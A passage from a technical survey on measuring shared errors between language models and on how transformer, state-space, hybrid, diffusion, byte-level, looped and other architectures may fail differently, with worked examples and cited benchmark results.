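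Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, treat unanimous wrong answers as candidates for human review. When two of their three models were both wrong, they chose the same option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after a shuffle that broke the link between answers and questions. Because models share wrong answers this often, unanimity alone cannot show that the answer key is wrong. Deleting every question that all the models fail would remove the failures the test is meant to count. People should check the joint failures and a random sample of the other questions, then correct or delete the faulty ones.

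Answers that the grading software cannot read need a separate category. In that audit, one of the three models answered about 10% of the questions in prose, where the software expected a letter. If the software marks such answers wrong, two models that often answer in prose will seem to share a weakness. Degtiarev and colleagues leave these answers out of the vote, but they should count as failures if the real system cannot read them either.

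### Letters, seeds and prompts

Two models that always answer "A", whatever the question, would be right and wrong on the same questions, with an error consistency of 1. Real models have milder forms of this bias. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 models 500 questions and looked for groups of questions that the same models got right or wrong. After overall skill, the largest pattern followed the letter of the correct answer. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the new letters. This pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose "A" in 81% of its replies.

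The remedy is to ask each question four times, shifting the answer options by one place each time, and count it as correct only if the model is right every time. A guesser with a fixed preference for some letters then succeeds at most once in 256 questions. However, a model that is right three times out of four counts as wrong, so this method overstates how often it would fail in normal use. After this correction, Ali found only a marginal pattern, which disappeared when the set included only one model from each group of close relatives, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 of the same size. Testers should check for near-duplicate models before treating a pattern as a general weakness of language models.

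The way testers run the models can also create shared errors. Models often choose their words partly at random, using numbers from a generator that starts from a "seed". If all the questions in a run have the same seed, a number that happens to favour "B" can favour it on many of them. Ali put the same questions to a single model many times. Its knowledge did not change between runs, so no group of questions should have been answered right or wrong together. Such groups appeared in all three experiments where the questions in a run shared a seed or a set of worked examples, but in none of 12 experiments with a separate seed for every answer. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters from the shared examples. It is therefore safest to give each answer its own seed and to repeat the test with different examples.

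### Multiple choice hides joint failures

Lucky guesses make joint failure rarer on multiple-choice tests. If 18 models know nothing about a question and guess independently among four options, the chance that all are wrong is 0.75¹⁸, or 0.6%. If the question were open-ended, they would almost certainly all fail.

Chen tested this on 79 GPQA questions. In multiple-choice form, there were no questions that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 questions, or 12.7%. The subject matter was the same, so the difference came from the format. The exact rate depends on the grading rule. Five AI judges decided by majority vote, but the rate would have been 3.8% if an answer had needed only one judge's approval and 24% if it had needed all five. A multiple-choice test could therefore greatly understate how often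 models will fail together in a system that writes free text.

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. CAPA computed from answers alone is therefore the same as error consistency.

### How many failures are enough

Even a well-designed test gives uncertain results if it contains few failures. Seven joint failures in 100 questions are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%. With 70 in 1,000, the range narrows to between 5.5% and 8.8%.

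The bootstrap is the usual way to find the range for error consistency and CAPA. A program draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the score. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For A and B, the range for error consistency is roughly 0.59 to 0.74. With only 100 questions it would be about 0.4 to 0.9, too wide to distinguish most pairs of models. Klein and colleagues found that the range is still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, and that many published differences between image models were too small to be reliable. To compare two pairs of models, the program should use the same random draw of questions for both pairs and find the range of the difference between their scores.

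The bootstrap doesn't help if there were no joint failures, because every redrawn test will also have none. An upper bound can instead be calculated directly. If the true joint failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no joint failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the upper 95% bound on the rate. No joint failures in 300 tests therefore means the rate is probably below 1%. For 130 GPQA questions with no joint failures, the upper bound is 2.3%. Chen reports 3% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

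The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. A hundred questions, each worded 30 ways, provide fewer than 3,000 independent tests, because a model that gets one wording wrong will often get the others wrong too.

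## Attention, state-space layers and hybrids

A language model often needs a detail from much earlier in a text. If a contract names the tenant on page 1, the model may need the name again on page 40. Transformers and state-space models carry such details forward in different ways, and varying this mechanism is the most developed way to build models with different architectures. The rest of the network is often similar. *Priming* (2026) describes both kinds of model as alternating layers that combine information from different positions with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

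### Attention keeps an entry for every token

An attention layer starts with a list of numbers x for each token. It multiplies x by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value: q = W_q x, k = W_k x and v = W_v x. A key is like the label on a folder, a value is like the folder's contents, and a query is like a search term. The layer compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. This gives each token a score, q · kᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

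wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ).

The output is the weighted average of the values, Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ. The exponential makes the lookup sharp, since a score 4 points higher gives 55 times the weight.

Suppose the text is "The red door's code is 7. The blue door's code is 4. The green door's code is 9. The red door's code is". The layer has keys of (1, 0) for red, (0, 1) for blue and (0.6, 0.8) for green, with the codes as values. Real keys are much longer and every token has one, but the arithmetic is the same. A query of (10, 0) for red gives scores of 10 for red, 0 for blue and 6 for green. Red gets 98.2% of the weight and green gets 1.8%, so the output is 7.04, close enough to 7 for the model to continue correctly. Adding hundreds of other doors to the text would not change the entry for red, although doors with similar keys would take some of its weight.

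The drawback is that the store grows with the text. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that a standard attention layer in Olmo 3's configuration would hold 268 million numbers after 32,768 tokens. Developers have found ways to shrink the entries. According to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), the attention layers of Kimi Linear store only 576 numbers per token, but they still add an entry for every token.

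### State-space layers keep a running summary

A state-space layer has a state h of fixed size. It updates the state at each token and calculates its output y from it:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

A controls how much of the old state remains, B controls how the layer writes the new input x into it, and C controls what the layer reads out. The layer keeps no separate copy of x. Because the update only multiplies and adds, graphics chips can process many steps of a training text at once, which they could not do with older recurrent networks.

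In S4, an early state-space design, A, B and C are the same for every token, so a password fades as fast as a filler word. Mamba made the layer selective by calculating B, C and a step size Δ from the current token. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the update as hₜ = exp(ΔₜA)hₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ, where A is negative. If A is −1, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and adds very little of the new token, while a step size of 2 keeps only 14% and gives the new token a lot of weight. A trained layer can therefore skip filler and clear old state when an important token arrives.

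In the example with the doors, B is the key, x is the code and C is the query. If nothing fades, the state is 7 × (1, 0) = (7, 0) after the first sentence and (7, 4) after the second. Multiplying the state by the key for red still gives exactly 7, and multiplying it by the key for blue gives exactly 4. The third sentence adds 9 × (0.6, 0.8), which makes the state (12.4, 11.2), so a lookup for red now returns 12.4 instead of 7. A state of two numbers has room for only two keys at right angles to each other, so a third key has to overlap with at least one of them. The layer had to compress all three codes before it reached the point in the text where one of them is needed.

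Later designs mostly change what happens to the old contents of the state. The state is usually a matrix, S, to which the layer adds vkᵀ, the product of a value and a key. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts several of these designs in a common notation, in which I is the identity matrix.

| Design | Update | Effect on older contents |
|---|---|---|
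| RetNet | Sₜ = γSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | Everything fades at a constant rate |
| Mamba-2 | Sₜ = γₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | Everything fades at a rate that depends on the token |
| DeltaNet | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ | The layer erases what it had stored under the new key |
| Gated DeltaNet | Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ | The layer erases as in DeltaNet, and everything else fades |

With β = 1, DeltaNet would first look up the green door's code in the state (7, 4), which returns 7.4. It then adds only the missing 1.6 times the green key, which changes the state to (7.96, 5.28). A lookup for green now returns exactly 9, and a lookup for red is off by about 1 instead of 5.4. If the text later changes the red door's code to 3, DeltaNet replaces the old code, whereas a layer that only adds would add 3 to it.

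RWKV-7, from a separate line of recurrent models, uses a more flexible version of this erase-and-write step. Mamba-3 keeps the gradual fading of Mamba-2 and also lets pairs of numbers in the state rotate, which matters for keeping count. Of these recurrent designs, only the Mamba family comes from the state-space tradition.

### How much fits into a fixed state

The size of a layer's state sets a hard limit on how much text it can copy exactly. Suppose the state has 65,536 values of 16 bits each, or about 1.05 million bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits, so the state can hold at most about 67,000 tokens. For longer texts, there are more possible texts than possible states, so some different texts must leave the layer in the same state, and nothing that reads only the state can distinguish them. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove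 in *Repeat After Me* that if a model's entire state has fewer than L log₂ D − 1 bits, it will copy fewer than half of all possible texts of L tokens from a vocabulary of D correctly.

Each recurrent layer has its own state, so a model with many of them has a higher total limit. Ordinary prose also takes fewer bits than random tokens because it is more predictable. By this calculation, one recurrent layer of Olmo Hybrid, with 0.55 million values, could hold more than half a million random tokens.

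Real models hold far less. To use every bit, a layer would need a near-perfect code, which would have to be learned from text that rarely requires exact copying. Keys can also overlap. In Olmo Hybrid, each block of the state has keys of 96 numbers, so at most 96 keys can be at right angles to each other, and further entries interfere with earlier ones, as the green door did. Merrill and colleagues trained a purely recurrent model with this type of layer to look up one entry in a list of zeros and ones, where a list of 128 entries contains only 128 bits. The model was right 83% of the time with 64 entries and 68% with 128, compared with 50% for guessing.

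### Tests of copying and recall

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million weights to copy strings of random letters. With strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models to learn the task. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, both kinds of model learned to copy strings of those lengths perfectly. As the test strings grew longer than that, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined much more gradually.

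The transformers had learned to find where the last few letters appeared earlier and output the letter that came next. This method has its own weakness, because when a long passage appears twice, the letters match in two places. In a test with repeated passages, the transformers failed once the repeats were too long.

The same study also gave pretrained language models a phone book and asked them for one person's number. Pythia, a family of transformers, did much better than Mamba models of similar size. Training data or a general weakness in Mamba is unlikely to explain the gap, because both families were trained on the Pile, a public text collection, and Mamba was better at predicting the next token of that text. Two models with similar language scores can therefore differ greatly in how well they look up information in their input.

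Newer recurrent layers have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Lahoti and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens. Their transformer scored 48.9% at extracting facts from web pages and 58.4% at extracting them from US Food and Drug Administration documents, while the standard version of Mamba-3 scored 28.5% and 23.4%. The two were much closer on trivia questions with a supporting text, scoring 67.5% and 64.5%. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), ordinary attention scored between 89 and 99 across four settings of a test that hides a fact in 2,000 tokens of text. The basic version of Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layer in Kimi Linear, scored between 2 and 79.

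In Lahoti and colleagues' experiment, the result reversed on longer texts. All the models had trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, the transformer found none of the hidden facts, while a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet model found 99.8% of the easiest kind and 34–50% of the harder ones. They suspect the cause is how their transformer marks the positions of tokens. Developers usually fix this by training transformers further on long texts, so in a finished product the failure would appear only at much greater lengths.

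### Keeping track of changes

Answering some questions requires following a long series of changes, an ability researchers call state tracking. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the example of five people who each have a coin, all dimes except Carl's. Alice and Carl trade coins, then two others trade, and so on. To say who has the odd coin at the end, a model has to apply the trades in order. Following the variables in a program, or chess moves given only as "from" and "to" squares, can also require state tracking.

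A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it runs a fixed number of processing rounds before each answer, however long its input is. Theorists have shown that this restricts it to a class of highly parallel problems called TC⁰. If a widely held conjecture is right, tracking who holds what through an arbitrarily long series of trades among five people is outside this class.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that S4 and Mamba have the same limit as transformers in tracking who holds which coin after a series of trades, even though they read one token at a time. Mamba multiplies each number in its state by a separate factor, and these multiplications give the same result in any order, but the order of the trades matters. If Alice trades with Bob and then Bob trades with Carl, the coins end up in different places than if Bob and Carl trade first.

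Researchers trained models to track sequences of rearrangements of five objects and recorded how many layers each design needed to be right more than 90% of the time. An older kind of recurrent network needed only one layer at every length tested, while transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. Transformers needed at least as many layers as Mamba and often more. Pairing a transformer with an early Mamba model therefore provides little protection against mistakes in this kind of tracking, even though the two designs process text differently.

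The remedy was to double β in the erasing part of the erase-and-write formula, as in Olmo Hybrid. This lets DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet swap values in the state. For a state of two numbers and a key k = (1, −1)/√2, multiplying the state by I − kkᵀ replaces both numbers with their average, which loses the difference between them, while multiplying by I − 2kkᵀ swaps them. RWKV-7 can also do this kind of state tracking. However, Merrill and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear do not use the doubled version.

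Mamba-3's rotations solve an easier problem, which is deciding whether the number of ones in a text is odd or even. Each "1" produces a half turn, and two half turns cancel out, so the final position gives the answer. On a scale where guessing scores about 0, Mamba-3 scored 100 on this task and Mamba-2 scored 0.9. The task is within TC⁰, as *M²RNN* (2026) explains, so success at it does not show that a model can follow the five coins.

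In the Olmo Hybrid study, Merrill and colleagues tested both abilities on short programs. The models had to follow variables through a series of swaps, look up an entry in a list, or combine the two by using a variable's value after many swaps to choose which entry to look up. The table gives the models' accuracy on the longest programs, which had 128 swaps or entries.

| Model | Following swaps | Looking up an entry | Both together |
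|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Much worse than on short programs | Near perfect | Much worse than on short programs |
| Recurrent, doubled β | Near perfect | 68% | Much worse than on short programs |
| Recurrent, ordinary β | 22% | 67% | Weak |
| Hybrid, doubled β | Near perfect | 100% | Near perfect |
| Hybrid, ordinary β | 36% | 100% | 57% |
| Guessing | 20% | 50% | 50% |

A hybrid can solve the combined task, which neither kind of layer can solve alone. Its recurrent layers work out where the variable ends up, and its attention layers fetch the entry. The proof relies on the conjecture about TC⁰. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves a similar advantage for hybrids without the conjecture, for models that may write down a few intermediate steps.

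A model that writes down who has which coin after every trade turns one long problem into many short ones. The limit on transformers is therefore most likely to cause errors when a model has to answer immediately or when it skips steps.

### Which mistakes should differ

From these limits we can predict where each design will make mistakes that the other doesn't. A purely recurrent model is likely to have trouble recalling details that seemed unimportant when it read them, such as the serial number in the middle of a repair log. It is also likely to mix up the details of similar items, as with the green and red doors. It should do better if the question comes before the document, because it can then select what to keep. The order should matter less for a transformer, which can still consult every entry later.

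A transformer should be more likely to lose count in a long series of changes and to jump to the wrong copy of a repeated clause. It may also fail suddenly on texts longer than any it trained on. A recurrent model with doubled β should handle the changes better.

These mechanisms give no reason to expect the two designs to disagree about simple facts, such as the capital of Australia. Jelassi and colleagues point out that their limit applies to memory of the current text, not to what a model has stored in its weights. A test made up of short factual questions could therefore miss most of the differences expected from these mechanisms, so testers should include long documents, exact quotations and long series of updates.

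There is little evidence yet that the difference in state tracking affects everyday work. After the second stage of training, Olmo Hybrid scored 32.9 on a group of coding tests and Olmo 3 scored 32.1, although Olmo Hybrid should be good at following code. On a coding test that played no part in Olmo 3's development, the scores were 17.7 and 17.8. Merrill and colleagues found that doubling β made almost no difference to how well models learned ordinary text, so developers who judge a design by its average language score have little reason to include the doubling.

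### How hybrids mix the layers

Most hybrids alternate the two kinds of layer in a regular pattern. Qwen3.5 repeats a sequence of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. Kimi Linear has 20 recurrent and 7 attention layers, with an extra attention layer at the end, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). Zamba2 shares attention blocks across several depths, and its largest version has them at 13 of its 81 positions. Falcon-H1 instead runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side in every block and adds their outputs, as *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) describes.

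Early large hybrids used little attention. Jamba had seven Mamba layers for each attention layer, and MiniMax used a similar ratio in a model with hundreds of billions of weights. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) cites a controlled comparison of models with 8 billion weights, in which a hybrid with a small share of attention beat both the pure attention model and the pure state-space model.

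Wang and colleagues trained 72 models of up to 1.3 billion weights to test the effect of the ratio of recurrent to attention layers. They varied it from 24:1 to 3:1 and also trained purely recurrent models. General language scores hardly changed. On a test of recall in longer texts, the purely recurrent models scored about 0.1 to 0.35 and the transformer about 0.42. At 3:1, most of the hybrids came close to the transformer or passed it. RetNet, whose memory fades at a constant rate, stayed near zero even with attention layers added, so the type of recurrent layer matters too.

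The Kimi Team's comparison also favoured 3:1. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports perplexities of 5.77 for attention alone, 5.66 at 1:1, 5.65 at 3:1 and 5.70 at 7:1. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. In the Olmo Hybrid experiments, 3:1 was also the best overall at the larger sizes, though 1:1 and 7:1 beat the transformer too. The Olmo Hybrid team ran its own comparison but knew of the Qwen and Kimi models, although *What Broke & Why* treats the three teams' agreement as independent.

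All of these developers were looking for the best model, not the most unusual one. A builder who wants a model to pair with a transformer could use a 7:1 ratio of recurrent to attention layers, or even less attention. The model would probably lose little general language ability, but it would lose some recall. Hybrids with the same ratio and similar recurrent layers may also be too alike to serve as backups for one another.

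### What a hybrid gives up

Developers add attention to a recurrent model to remove its most distinctive weakness, which is looking up details. This makes it a better model, but its effect on joint failures depends on whether the resulting hybrid can make swaps. Suppose that a test has 10 questions on looking up details and 10 on following changes, and that a transformer fails only the 10 on following changes. A recurrent model that can make swaps fails only the lookups, so the two models never fail on the same question. If the builder replaces the recurrent model with a hybrid that cannot make swaps, the hybrid answers the lookups correctly but fails the same 10 questions as the transformer. Each model still fails 10 questions, but now all 10 failures are joint. A hybrid that can make swaps would answer those 10 correctly too.

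Real models will not divide the questions so neatly. Still, a buyer should find out a hybrid's ratio of attention to recurrent layers, which recurrent layer it uses, and whether that layer can make swaps.

The shared attention layers may also cause shared mistakes. If a hybrid relies on attention to find a clause in a contract, it could pick the same wrong copy as a transformer. Wang and colleagues and the Olmo Hybrid team report how accurate their models are but not whether they fail on the same questions, so their results don't settle this. In one test in *What Broke & Why*, removing a hybrid's recurrent layers made perplexity more than 35,000 times worse, while removing its attention layers made it about 82 times worse. This suggests that the hybrid relies mostly on its recurrent layers. But hybrids usually have several times as many recurrent layers as attention layers, so removing them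 does more damage anyway. The model had also never been trained with either kind missing, and the result does not show which layers cause its mistakes.

Some hybrids still differ from most transformers in how they represent the order of tokens. In Kimi Linear and the models of *FG²-GDN* (2026), the attention layers receive no direct position signals, so all information about order comes from the recurrent layers. Such hybrids may cope differently with very long texts. On a test with texts of about 64,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 when Merrill and colleagues removed its position signals and 76.9 when they kept the signals and extended them as in Olmo 3. Olmo 3 itself scored 70.9. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers attend to only the last 4,096 tokens, so both models have the same share of full attention. The comparison therefore does not show whether a hybrid does better or worse than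 a transformer with full attention in every layer.

Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) found in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* that the internal activity of six hybrids varied widely, so hybrids are not a uniform midpoint between the two architectures.

A purely recurrent model would differ more from a transformer than a hybrid does, but few capable ones are available. Lahoti and colleagues, who designed Mamba-3, expect developers to use recurrent layers mainly in hybrids, because a fixed-size state will always be worse than attention at recall.

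## Other ways to make a model different: writing order, input units and depth

Hybrids and state-space models change how a network carries information forward. But most of them still write one token after another, read the same kinds of token as a transformer, and run each layer once per token. A builder can also change any of these three, often while keeping the transformer's layers. Writing order has the most evidence, because several diffusion language models now work well enough to compare with ordinary ones.

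### Learning to fill in blanks

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. A diffusion language model instead starts with a passage of blanks or random tokens and improves all of it over several steps. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaDA, an early large example with 8 billion weights, trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens.

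For each training text, a program picks a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1 and blanks out each token with probability t. The network then guesses all the blanks at once, using the words on both sides. The training loss is

L = −E[(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | xₜ)],

where xₜ is the text with its blanks, the sum covers only the blanks, and E averages over texts, rates and positions of the blanks. Take the sentence "Anna ate an apple" with t = 0.5, and suppose the blanks fall on the last two words. If the network gives "an" a probability of 0.5 and "apple" 0.25, the negative logarithms add up to 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08, and dividing by t gives 4.16. Without the division, lightly masked texts would hardly count, because they have so few blanks. The average loss is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole text, which ordinary training minimizes directly.

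Older models such as Google's BERT were also trained to fill in masked words, but with a fixed fraction of the words masked, so they never trained on text that was entirely masked. LLaDA trains on text with any fraction masked, up to all of it, which is why it can write from scratch.

A diffusion model has a much more varied task than predicting the next token. An ordinary model learns four predictions from "Anna ate an apple", one for each word given the words before it. A diffusion model may have to predict any word from any selection of the others, which makes 32 possible predictions. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) gives the general count as n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ for a text of n tokens, so a ten-token text allows 5,120 predictions, compared with ten for an ordinary model.

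### Writing one sentence both ways

The table shows how each kind of model might write its answer when asked what Anna ate. Each square is a blank.

| Step | Token by token | Masked diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | Anna | Anna ate □ □ |
| 2 | Anna ate | Anna ate □ apple |
| 3 | Anna ate an | Anna ate an apple |
| 4 | Anna ate an apple | |

In each pass, the diffusion model guesses every blank, keeps the guesses with the highest probability and blanks out the rest again. In the second pass it gives "apple" a higher probability than any word for the blank before it, where "an", "the" and "her" are all possible, so it keeps only "apple". That rules out "a" for the blank before it. The ordinary model has to write "an" before it writes "apple". Its internal activity may already represent "apple" at that point, but once it has written "an", "pear" no longer fits.

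Filling several blanks in one pass can also cause mistakes. Suppose the sentence could equally well end in "an apple" or "a pear". If the model picks both words independently in the same pass, half the time the result is "a apple" or "an pear". More passes solve the problem but take longer. Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models*, found that LLaDA and a later version of it wrote better code the fewer tokens they filled in per pass, down to one token per pass. Anyone testing a diffusion model should therefore use the same number of passes as the finished system will.

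LLaDA's type of diffusion also has its own commitment problem, because a token stays fixed once the model has revealed it, as *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains.

### A model that can revise its draft

DiffusionGemma can change its mind. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, announced it for Google in June 2026 as up to four times as fast as ordinary text generation. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), it starts with a block of 256 random tokens instead of blanks. Each pass produces a guess for every position. The model keeps the guesses it is surest of, until their combined uncertainty reaches a limit, and replaces the others with new random tokens. Since any token might be wrong, the training loss covers every position in the block:

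L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | xₜ, z, H),

where z carries the guesses from the previous pass and H is the earlier text. The model stops when its guesses are confident and no longer change, which takes about 12 passes on average. It then freezes the block and starts the next one, so a long answer still grows from left to right.

Google's team asked DiffusionGemma and the ordinary model it is based on, Gemma 4, to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and give the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 wrote −1, then worked out that the answer was −25 and had to add a correction. DiffusionGemma also favoured −1 at first, but changed to −15 and then −25 as it developed the reasoning below.

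Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* when they asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800. Its draft answer changed from 9 to the correct 8 once it had filled in the square roots. When asked for two sentences on photosynthesis, it settled on a length of about 55 tokens in the first pass, before choosing the words, and ended up using 50. In code, it often wrote the main loop before the variables the loop uses. But it sometimes committed to a wrong answer too early, especially when a correction would have shifted all the words after it.

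The difference in everyday use is probably smaller than these examples suggest, because they require the model to give its answer first, which is the worst case for an ordinary model. A model that reasons before it answers can avoid the mistake without any change to its design.

### Which mistakes diffusion could change

Besides hasty answers, the most likely candidates are facts that a model knows in only one direction. An ordinary model trained on "A is B" often cannot get from B back to A, which is called the reversal curse. Nie and Zhu's team gave models lines from famous Chinese poems and asked for the line after or before each one. GPT-4o was right 82.7% of the time going forward and 34.3% going backward. Qwen2.5 7B scored 75.9% and 38.0%, and LLaDA scored 48.8% and 42.4%. LLaDA was the best of the three at going backward, but it still missed most of the lines, and its two scores are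 close largely because it was worse at going forward.

The gain seems to come from the training task. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared several ways of training with blanks and found that a model could reverse a fact only if its training had made it predict the first half. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. Google converted DiffusionGemma from Gemma 4 using less than 10% of the original number of training tokens, so it may have kept many of the facts that Gemma stored in only one direction.

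Sudoku is another promising case, since a digit in one corner can depend on one in the opposite corner. In Bertolani and colleagues' tests, the diffusion model Dream solved 75% of the puzzles and LLaDA 46%, while two ordinary Qwen3 models solved 2% and 8%. Three diffusion models that write in blocks or short windows solved between 1% and 28%. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, so models with a shared lineage can still behave very differently. But these models also differ in data and post-training. In Google's own test, DiffusionGemma solved no Sudokus until it had trained on some, after which it solved 84%.

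Diffusion models also fail in their own ways. DiffusionGemma occasionally gets stuck repeating a word, which Google's team attributes to the small number of passes. An ordinary model could easily catch that. But if both models have learned the same false fact, their different writing orders won't help one catch the other's error.

### Is it the architecture or the training?

Diffusion is a way of training and running a network, and it does not require a particular kind of layer. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) notes that the same method works with a transformer for text and a state-space model for DNA. LLaDA is a transformer in which every position can attend to the positions before and after it. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) could therefore compare diffusion and autoregressive training on one transformer design, changing only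 the direction of attention and the prediction target.

A third possible explanation for the diffusion model's advantage is that random blanks work as a kind of data augmentation. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained small models for 120 passes over the same 3 billion tokens. An ordinary model averaged 46.8 on six tests and a diffusion model 48.1. An ordinary model that had random blanks in its input but still predicted the next token scored 48.0, nearly the whole gain. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised an ordinary model's score to 51.3. These scores measure only accuracy, so the models could still make different mistakes, but they show how easily a gain from another cause can be attributed to diffusion.

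Post-training makes the comparison even harder to interpret. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a successor to LLaDA from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. Before post-training, it averaged 63.9, against 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B. After post-training, it averaged 67.1 and Qwen 77.1, a gap they attribute largely to reinforcement learning that only Qwen had received.

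Other kinds of diffusion may behave differently again. One kind gradually adds noise to the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. Methods that use masks or random tokens had largely replaced it, but *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) describes its comeback.

### Reading bytes instead of tokens

The tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. It might split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" and pass the network one number for each piece. Those numbers do not indicate which letters each piece contains, so the network has to learn from other text that the pieces have three r's in total. Digits cause a similar problem. A tokenizer that groups them in threes from the left splits 12345 into 123 and 45, and 1234 into 123 and 4, so the token 123 stands for 12,300 in the first number and 1,230 in the second.

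A byte-level model reads text as the bytes in which a computer stores it, which for English means one per letter, digit or space. An English token is roughly four bytes long, so running a large network on every byte is slow. Many designs therefore use a small network to group the bytes into chunks, run the large network on the chunks, and turn its output back into bytes. Some end a chunk wherever the next byte is hard to predict, so the large network runs less often on predictable word endings and more often on unusual names.

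In December 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released Bolmo, a byte-level model converted from Olmo 3. Bolmo does better than Olmo 3 on questions about letters and comes close on most other tests. A byte-level model should make different mistakes from a token-based one with spelling, typing errors, long numbers, rare names and product codes. But Bolmo probably shares most of Olmo 3's factual mistakes, because it inherited most of what Olmo 3 had learned.

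### Running the same layers again

A looped model passes its internal activity through the same layers several times before it produces a token. A block of 24 layers that runs four times does as much processing as 96 layers, with the weights of only 24. The number of passes can vary, so that a hard token gets more than an easy one.

This could help with long series of changes, such as the coin trades in the previous section. A network can merge 128 trades in pairs, leaving 64 combined rearrangements, then 32, and so on, until one remains after seven rounds. Each doubling of the list adds a round. An ordinary transformer eventually runs out of layers, but a looped one can run its block again if it has learned this method in training.

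ByteDance's Ouro models, from October 2025, run their layers up to four times, and a small exit gate can end the loop early. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 always runs its middle layers twice. Both have a fixed maximum number of passes, so they should handle somewhat longer problems than an unlooped model but will still hit a limit. An exit gate could also cause new mistakes by stopping too soon on a problem that only looks easy. The extra passes produce no text, so a mistake in them is harder to trace than one in written reasoning. Builders can combine looping with other options, as in *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

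### Predicting representations

The models described so far learn by predicting raw data, such as tokens or bytes. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a representation of the data instead. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learned this way from more than a million hours of video. One network, the encoder, turns the visible parts of a clip into lists of numbers, and a second network predicts the lists for the hidden parts. The loss is the distance between these predictions and the lists that a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces from the full clip. Using this copy is a safeguard against the encoder getting a perfect score by producing the same list for everything.

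If a model predicts the pixels in a video of a tree in the wind, every misplaced leaf adds to its error, although nobody could predict where each leaf will be. V-JEPA 2 can omit the leaves from its representation and keep the trunk and the person walking past. It might therefore be better than a pixel-predicting model at anticipating movement and worse at detecting a hairline crack or small print.

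Despite the word "architecture" in its name, JEPA is mostly a change of training objective, and V-JEPA 2's encoder is a transformer. V-JEPA 2 does not write text, so Meta connected it to a language model to test it on questions about videos. The language model adds errors of its own.

### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each large feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts. For every token, a small router scores the experts and picks a few. The layer's output is the weighted sum of their outputs, y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight. The version of Gemma 4 behind DiffusionGemma has 128 experts plus a shared one. Each token uses eight of the 128 and the shared expert. The model has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only about 3.8 billion of them per token.

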